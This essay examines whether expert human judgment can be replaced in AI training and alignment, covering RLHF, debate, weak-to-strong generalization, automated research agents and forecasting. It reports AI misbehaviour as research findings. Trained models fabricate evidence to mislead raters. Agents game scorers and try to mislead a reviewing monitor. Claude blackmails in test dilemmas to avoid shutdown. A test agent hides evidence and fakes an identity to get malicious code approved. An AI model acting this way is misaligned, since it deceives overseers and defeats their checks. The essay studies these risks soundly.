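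Models can already help specify what people want. Constitutional AI needed only short principles because the model had learned from ordinary text what people consider harmful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called it a close call whether to prefer what Claude 3 Opus or a median human would want after ideal reflection. That is a reason to consult a model about values, but it doesn't give the model authority over anyone. The comparison also concerns one existing model, and evhub remains very worried about future ones.

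### When people approve wrong answers

Expert judgment can be insufficient as well as scarce. More experts would solve a shortage, but even when plenty are available, they can reach the wrong verdict.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes this worse. They used two tasks with known answers:

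- In question answering, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
- In programming, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on tests of their own.

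The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters and had people judge their answers from before and after reinforcement learning. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded models for passing the two easiest tests, which imitates how the students checked programs.

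| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators spent as much time on each answer as before, or slightly more, so laziness does not explain the increase in approvals.

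An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing, so hiring more evaluators would not help. If three evaluators with that error rate judged every answer independently, their majority vote would be wrong 63 percent of the time. Adding votes helped with InstructGPT's raters only because each was right more than half the time.

The trained question-answering model had learned to make up more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Nobody had trained either model to deceive,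 but the reward depended on whether an answer looked right, which was easier to achieve than a correct answer.

These were small models from several generations ago, and the evaluators worked under time limits. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful judgment was good enough for this task but too expensive to use on every answer. Giving raters more time isn't a complete remedy, though. People with no time limit supplied the ratings behind the task-specific reward model, and training on that model led to the largest rise in errors. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correctness, the answers improved and misled people far less often, but this works only where someone already knows the correct answer.

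A developer might not notice the problem, because their own spot checks rely on the same kind of judgment. A reward model's scores don't reveal it either. In an extreme case, Wu trained a reward model on preferences after randomly reversing half of them, which left no information about quality. Picking the highest-scoring answer from up to 64 candidates was no better than picking at random, yet the chosen answer's score kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

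Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to detect flawed programs. It did little better than chance on programs from a model that had gone through ordinary preference training. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise models on tasks they can't easily judge unaided. Much of the early work tested critique and debate.

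In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer and a person checks them. This helps if checking a flaw is easier than finding it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Human judgment still helped, because people working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

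In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues but hiding the passage from the judges. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. In an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, with people as debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

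The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment also heard only one side, so an opponent might have exposed some of the made-up evidence. But Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of these aids, apart from the 2022 work on summaries, did not use subtle, misleading errors. Reading questions also suit debate unusually well because either side can quote the passage, while two models arguing about which research project deserves funding have nothing comparable to quote.

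### Learning more than the teacher knows

Critique and debate are meant to improve the supervisor. Another approach is to keep a weak supervisor and find ways to train a strong model well on the supervisor's imperfect labels. When the strong model ends up better than its supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. Experiments usually use a small model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of a future system with more knowledge than they have.

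The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and scores 75 percent has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

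A student model can outperform its teacher because it already learned a lot in pretraining. As with AI preference labels, scattered errors in the teacher's labels do little harm, but the student can learn a consistent error, such as approving answers because they sound confident. Human evaluators make both kinds of error, so a high PGR (performance gap recovered) with a small model as the teacher may not carry over to human teachers.

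In the first large study (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They used a training method that let GPT-4 give confident answers that differed from these labels. With this method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model but below its own full ability.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

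By 2026, Anthropic could give the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that trains the student to write critiques for the teacher, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling was 80 percent, the student would score 64.6 percent with the researchers' best method and 79.4 percent with the agents' best method.

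One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the student's prediction. Suppose the teacher picks answer A on a kind of example where it is right 70 percent of the time, but the student gives B an 80 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58 to 1, or a 37 percent chance, so the corrected label leans toward B. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student.

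The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they measured the model's own opinions too crudely. The agents' best method did carry over from chat answers to mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some found the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked and ignored the teacher. The researchers tried to patch the setup, but the agents found new ways to cheat. The researchers therefore recommend testing any method the agents find on new datasets.

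A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known problems in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Its score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26 percent (sycophancy) to 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

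For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't present this as a fair contest of judgment, and it isn't one, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, which is more telling. When the score is trustworthy, trying many methods at about $4 an hour per agent seems to work at least as well as expert guidance.

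In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten chosen problems, and the early version of Opus had already had some alignment-related training.

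The agents took over the work of proposing and testing fixes, but people still chose the problems, the benchmarks and the rules. Both teams say these choices now need human effort. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and if nobody has seen a failure yet, there is no benchmark for an agent to optimize. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets the agents' errors pass unnoticed. Even with benchmarks and a monitoring model in place, 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study involved cheating. Most were attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same method, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals.

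PGR has the same limitation. Calculating it requires correct labels, and on a task that no person can judge, nobody knows the ceiling or the student's true score.

### How far alignment training carries over

Nobody can write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so the amount of human judgment needed to align it depends on how broadly it generalizes from each example.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved:

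| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behavior in situations almost the same as the test helped surprisingly little, while training on explanations of why the behavior was right helped much more. The advice data, in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to talk about it, was the most efficient, although it looked least like the test. The model trained on it also did best on a separate automated audit of overall misbehavior, where training on dilemmas like the test brought no improvement.

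Anthropic's released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Training directly on a test can therefore make a problem harder to detect without removing it.

People wrote Claude's constitution but little of the advice data. Claude used sections of the constitution to invent dilemmas, draft advice, and then rewrite the advice to fit the constitution better. Without the final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Compute replaced human judgment here, as Claude turned a single document into millions of tokens of worked reasoning.

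In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related tests, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

A written explanation can also settle what the examples leave open. A refusal, for instance, fits both a rule against causing harm and a rule against embarrassing the developer. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their specifications differed. Someone still has to decide which rule a model should learn.

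Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalization when they trained on cases like the test, and their better methods succeeded on a limited set of tests with older models. They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Together, the accounts suggest that teaching reasons works better than teaching examples, but that developers can't yet predict how widely a given lesson will generalize. Because developers have to check each time, better training reduces the need for written examples more than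 the need for detection.

Detection may also be getting harder. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

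### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, gave the most pessimistic recent forecast. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

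He is concerned that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. Both men regard training on human ratings as a temporary fix.

Christiano's main example came from a test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and needed a human maintainer's approval. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The models in the 2024 experiment had learned to win approval from people checking their answers, whereas this agent treated a person's approval as an obstacle to its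 task and looked for ways around it.

The example and the 2024 experiment both support the mechanism behind Christiano's warning, that a model can satisfy a human check without doing what the person wanted. If that is right, paying for more ratings of the same kind would further train the model to pass the check. Neither shows that a takeover is likely, and the probabilities are Christiano's personal estimates.

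Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, according to the summary of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves. People would then have to check whether the solution was sound, using the same judgment that had proved insufficient.

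### What a substitute would have to show

A substitute for human detection of wrong answers would have to keep working after a model has trained against it. One could test this by repeating the 2024 experiment with an aid, such as a critic or a debate opponent, in both training and evaluation. In that experiment's worst case, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 percent. A good aid would prevent any increase on questions whose answers were hidden from everyone supervising.

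The aid would also have to find failures that nobody had listed. To test this, one team could secretly train a flaw into a model and have another team use the aid to look for it. Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials with no detected failures, or 60,000 if the aid detects only half of the failures. Developers can run that many trials with enough compute, but the trials have to resemble real use closely enough that the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

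Expert judgment is now the bottleneck in choosing and building tests, rather than in finding fixes, when a problem is known and has good benchmarks. It is still the bottleneck in finding fixes for problems that people can't measure or haven't yet imagined.

To take over the job of specifying what people want, a model would have to predict what they would decide after careful thought in cases they have not yet discussed, including cases where their written principles conflict. It would also have to report where they disagree instead of giving only an average view. People would still have to decide some of these cases themselves to check the model's predictions.

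A government, a company or a user can delegate a decision to a model, as people already do with each other, but a test score can't give the model that authority. They can delegate responsibly only if they can find out when the model goes wrong and take the decision back.

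## Whether past substitutions predict the next one

Researchers predicted shortages of labels, text and ratings, and developers worked around each one. If the pattern holds, they will work around the shortage of expert judgment too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasoned this way about AI progress in general in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said critics had argued that the data wasn't good enough or that models couldn't reason, and each time developers found a way around the problem or more scaling solved it. But he conceded that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would resemble the last ten.

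Laplace's rule of succession turns a track record like this into a probability. After s successes in n similar cases, the chance of success in the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After three successes in three cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80 percent chance that the next substitution will succeed. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones and that no failures were left out of the count.

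The pattern has at least two causes, which strengthens the argument. A scarce input is expensive, so developers have a motive to replace it. Each substitution has also given them better tools for the next. Self-supervised learning produced models that could rate web pages, rewrite them, and judge which of two answers was less harmful. Later models could grade professional work against a rubric. Models may already have learned much of expert judgment by the time it becomes the main constraint.

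### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human judgment limits what a model can learn, as well as costing money. If an expert scores a model's proposals before anyone tries them, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton call such scores "human prejudgement" and want to replace them with grounded rewards, which measure what happened after the model acted. A model that suggests cake recipes would learn from whether people liked the cake instead of from a chef's opinion of the recipe.

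"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practicing against a proof checker. The paper also argues that a model trained to match the experts of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get any further.

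People would still choose the goals. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn that into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the reward if the user was unhappy with the results. The user's report of the consequences replaces the expert's assessment of the advice. This works for a headache, because the patient can feel it go away, but not for a drug that might cause cancer in 20 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't finish overnight and that waiting for feedback may slow progress.

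Their case also rests partly on the claim that developers had used up, or soon would, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that progress from such data was slowing. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before. Anyone who trusts the inductive argument should have doubted this forecast of scarcity too. Silver later founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

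### Which forecasts people remember

Three successes in three cases may overstate how often substitution works, because shortages that developers overcame are more memorable than those that lasted. A lasting shortage becomes an ordinary expense or keeps a project from starting. Suppose researchers predicted 20 shortages and developers overcame 10. If people remember 80 percent of the shortages that developers overcame but only 20 percent of the others, they will recall eight successes and two failures, which suggests a success rate of 80 percent when the actual rate was 50 percent.

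The list of successes has an obvious omission, computing power, which still limits developers. Adding it as a failure makes the record three out of four, and Laplace's rule then gives a 67 percent chance of another success. The count also depends on how the cases are divided, since labels in general count as a success but labels that only a clinician can make do not. Even the success with text may be incomplete. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can keep expanding the supply of text. They warn that the main source of pretraining gains would stall if it can't, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

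Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because developers must have solved some shortages before anyone wrote about them. Nobody has compiled a full list of predictions, so we can't tell which bias is larger. The 80 percent figure is therefore weak evidence, and the argument has to depend on the reasons for the pattern.

### Losing the yardstick

Every earlier substitute had to pass a test based on a smaller set of trusted human judgments. CLIP's developers checked it against ImageNet's labels, and Lee and colleagues had people compare outputs from models trained on AI feedback with outputs from models trained on human feedback. If a model replaces the experts who would do the checking, no comparable test remains.

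This doesn't mean that the substitution would fail, only that we might not know if it had. Using one model to check another can make the problem harder to see. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the model it checks will create false confidence. Suppose a model gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong:

| | Errors the checker finds | Errors it misses |
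|---|---|---|
| Checker with different blind spots | 90 | 10 |
| Checker with mostly the same blind spots | 30 | 70 |

A developer who sees only the first column would think the model in the second row is three times as reliable, although seven times as many of its errors get through.

Human experts also seem to have no higher standard to be judged against. People trust a surgeon or an engineer because of a track record and because colleagues can criticize the work. I think models could in principle earn trust in the same way, but a track record takes time to build, and a new model replaces the old one every few months. Critics also help less if they are copies of the model they are criticizing.

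Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers shows how much their success depends on having a clear way to measure results. The agents far outperformed two human researchers at getting a strong model to learn from a weak one. But *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, hope to get around this by bootstrapping. If the agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, developers could use it to train models to judge vaguer work, such as whether a research project is well scoped. But developers could only confirm that the method works by testing it on tasks with known answers. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the performance gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, and the second-best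 recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. If results vary this much between two subjects with known answers, success in both would be weak evidence that a method works where nobody can check the answers.

### The verifier's rule

The earlier cases may also have been the easy ones. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which the table applies to three tasks I chose.

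| Property | Competition math | Forecasting an event next month | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | Yes | Yes, after the event | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Only for past events | No, often years |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | Only over many forecasts | Weakly |
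| Answers can be ranked by quality | No, only right or wrong | Yes | By opinion |

Karpathy reaches much the same conclusion in *Verifiability* by asking whether a model can practice a task. To practice, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Progress on other tasks depends on skills carrying over from those it can practice, or on imitating people.

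If developers start by automating the tasks they can check most easily, their past successes are weak evidence that they can automate the rest. Laplace's rule fails here because it treats the next task as similar to the earlier ones, which succeeded because they were easier to check.

The evidence for Wei's rule is limited, though, because it comes mainly from tasks that were easy to check. Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. Preference ratings are a partial counterexample to the rule. They lack its first property, agreement on what counts as a good answer, because people often disagree about which answer is better. AI feedback still replaced them for everyday requests.

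Wei also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make a task much easier to check. Rubrics do this for professional work. However, someone who understands the task has to do the preparation, so the hardest fields still need experts.

### Checking judgment against outcomes

Forecasting offers a way to test judgment without an expert, since events eventually show who was right. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about news events. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. A second model, with access to later news, determined whether it had. The reward was

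log p if the event happened, and log (1 − p) if it did not

Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores −0.61 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 90 percent scores −0.76.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) by 27 percent, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211. But the untrained model was only slightly better than always answering "50 percent," which would score 0.25. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data.

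Later projects have had models gather their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web before forecasting the outcomes of more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. It scored 0.254 on their version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the running cost. The test had only 265 questions, so the result is best read as a tie with a model that was about a year old. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which new questions keep arriving and real outcomes supply the rewards.

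Outcomes can replace expert judgment when they arrive soon enough. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved within days or weeks. The events had already happened, so there was no need to wait, but they had to be more recent than the model's training data, or the answers might have been in that data. A clean test of ten-year forecasts would need a model trained on nothing from the last ten years.

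Outcomes are also a poor guide if a model can produce early signs of success without succeeding. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an agent that improves a company's quarterly figures while creating a risk that surfaces years later. In an AI takeover, the case that worries Christiano, the outcome would come too late to use for training.

### Testing judges with planted errors

A faster test is to plant errors in a piece of work and count how many a judge finds. The errors' locations are already known, so nobody has to assess the whole work. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert 713 errors, each serious enough to undermine a central claim, into peer-reviewed machine learning papers. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39 percent of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and 19 percent when it could name three.

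*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found lower detection rates when two older open models wrote full reviews. The models caught 12 percent of 145 planted errors, and 22 percent when the prompt told them to cross-check claims. They also gave about the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to those they had clearly accepted. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received.

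*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which 607 human reviewers found an average of only 2.6 out of nine major planted errors, or 29 percent. GPT-5 was tested on different papers and errors, so we can't use these numbers to rank it against people. But a model may not have to be very good to match the human reviewing that science now relies on, and models have improved since these tests. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often found no errors. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 21 percent with ten guesses.

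Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If a judge finds 40 percent of the planted errors and 12 real ones, there are probably about 12/0.4 = 30 real errors, of which it has missed 18. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the judge finds real errors at half the rate, there are about 60, and it has missed 48. Somebody still has to decide how realistic the planted errors are, and the most worrying errors are the ones nobody thought to plant.

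This still helps answer the yardstick objection, because experts only have to check a sample of the test instead of judging every piece of work. Alharbi, for instance, used a model to identify which errors the reviews had caught, then checked 63 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 92 percent. A little expert time can also achieve a lot in training, as it did in Vanguard's experiment with search queries. It achieves less in measuring the best models, where a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

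### Expertise as the main limit

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI training, think the shortage of expertise has already arrived. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that cheap piecework was enough to teach models the basics, but that experts' "tacit knowledge, skills, and experience are now the bottleneck". They want specialists to spend months working full time to build environments that teach a whole job. To replace an infrastructure engineer, for example, a model must learn to keep a system secure and running when parts of it fail, and simple test cases don't measure that ability.

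They support this by comparing two earlier systems. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. The main difference was their training material. This is good evidence that the choice of material matters, but GPT-3 trained on ordinary text that nobody had written for that purpose, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether specialists are needed.

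Mechanize would profit if AI developers accepted this argument, and the article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Foody, whose company Mercor sells expert work, has a similar interest but gives a better reason to expect lasting demand. Professional work requires knowing both the general method for a task and how a particular company does it. A model could learn the general method once for everyone, but company practices are private, differ between companies, and change with company policy.

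The disagreement with the inductive argument is smaller than it looks, because Mechanize is itself trying to build a substitute. An environment that captures what an engineer knows lets a model practice without the engineer.

### Experts as auditors

Catalini and colleagues take a middle position, in which machines do most of the work while experts check it and accept responsibility for it. In their model, a company can safely automate a task if doing it by machine costs less than a worker's wage and if checking the result costs less than the company is willing to spend on checks. Computing power drives down the first cost. The second depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was good:

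cost of checking = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Experience makes experts faster, but it can raise their pay more than their speed. If an expert with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much. Companies will therefore pay for expert checks where failure would cost them a lot, as in medicine, and skip them where someone else bears the harm.

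Catalini and colleagues do not fit this theoretical model to data. It is consistent with what has happened so far in that experts have moved from writing answers to writing rubrics and reviewing results. But in the model, auditing may not last, because of what they call the codifier's curse. Each time an expert corrects a machine, the correction becomes training data for the machine that will replace the expert. Meanwhile, companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become the next auditors. Experts could therefore become scarcer and easier to replace at the same time.

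### What would change each side's mind

I think past substitutions are a good guide to the next one when the work produces results within weeks, but a poor guide when results take years or nobody can safely try the work. Better evidence could change this view.

Supporters of the inductive argument could test it on research proposals. They could have a model whose training data ends in 2024 rank proposals written just after that date, then check its ranking, and one made by experts at the time, against what the projects had achieved by 2026. If the model did as well as the experts across several fields, the yardstick objection would be much weaker. If models that forecast news well ranked proposals no better than chance, supporters should accept that skill at short-term prediction doesn't turn into judgment by itself.

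The best test of Mechanize's position would be a field in which developers stopped buying expert work. Expertise was the limit if models in that field stalled until the experts came back, but not if they kept improving.

Insurance premiums could test the auditing view, because someone has to pay when unchecked work fails. If insurers charged the same premium for work checked only by a model as for work checked by an expert, and claims over the following years showed that they were right to, experts would no longer be needed as auditors in that field. The test would not work for rare disasters, because an insurer can go many years without a claim and still have set the premium far too low.
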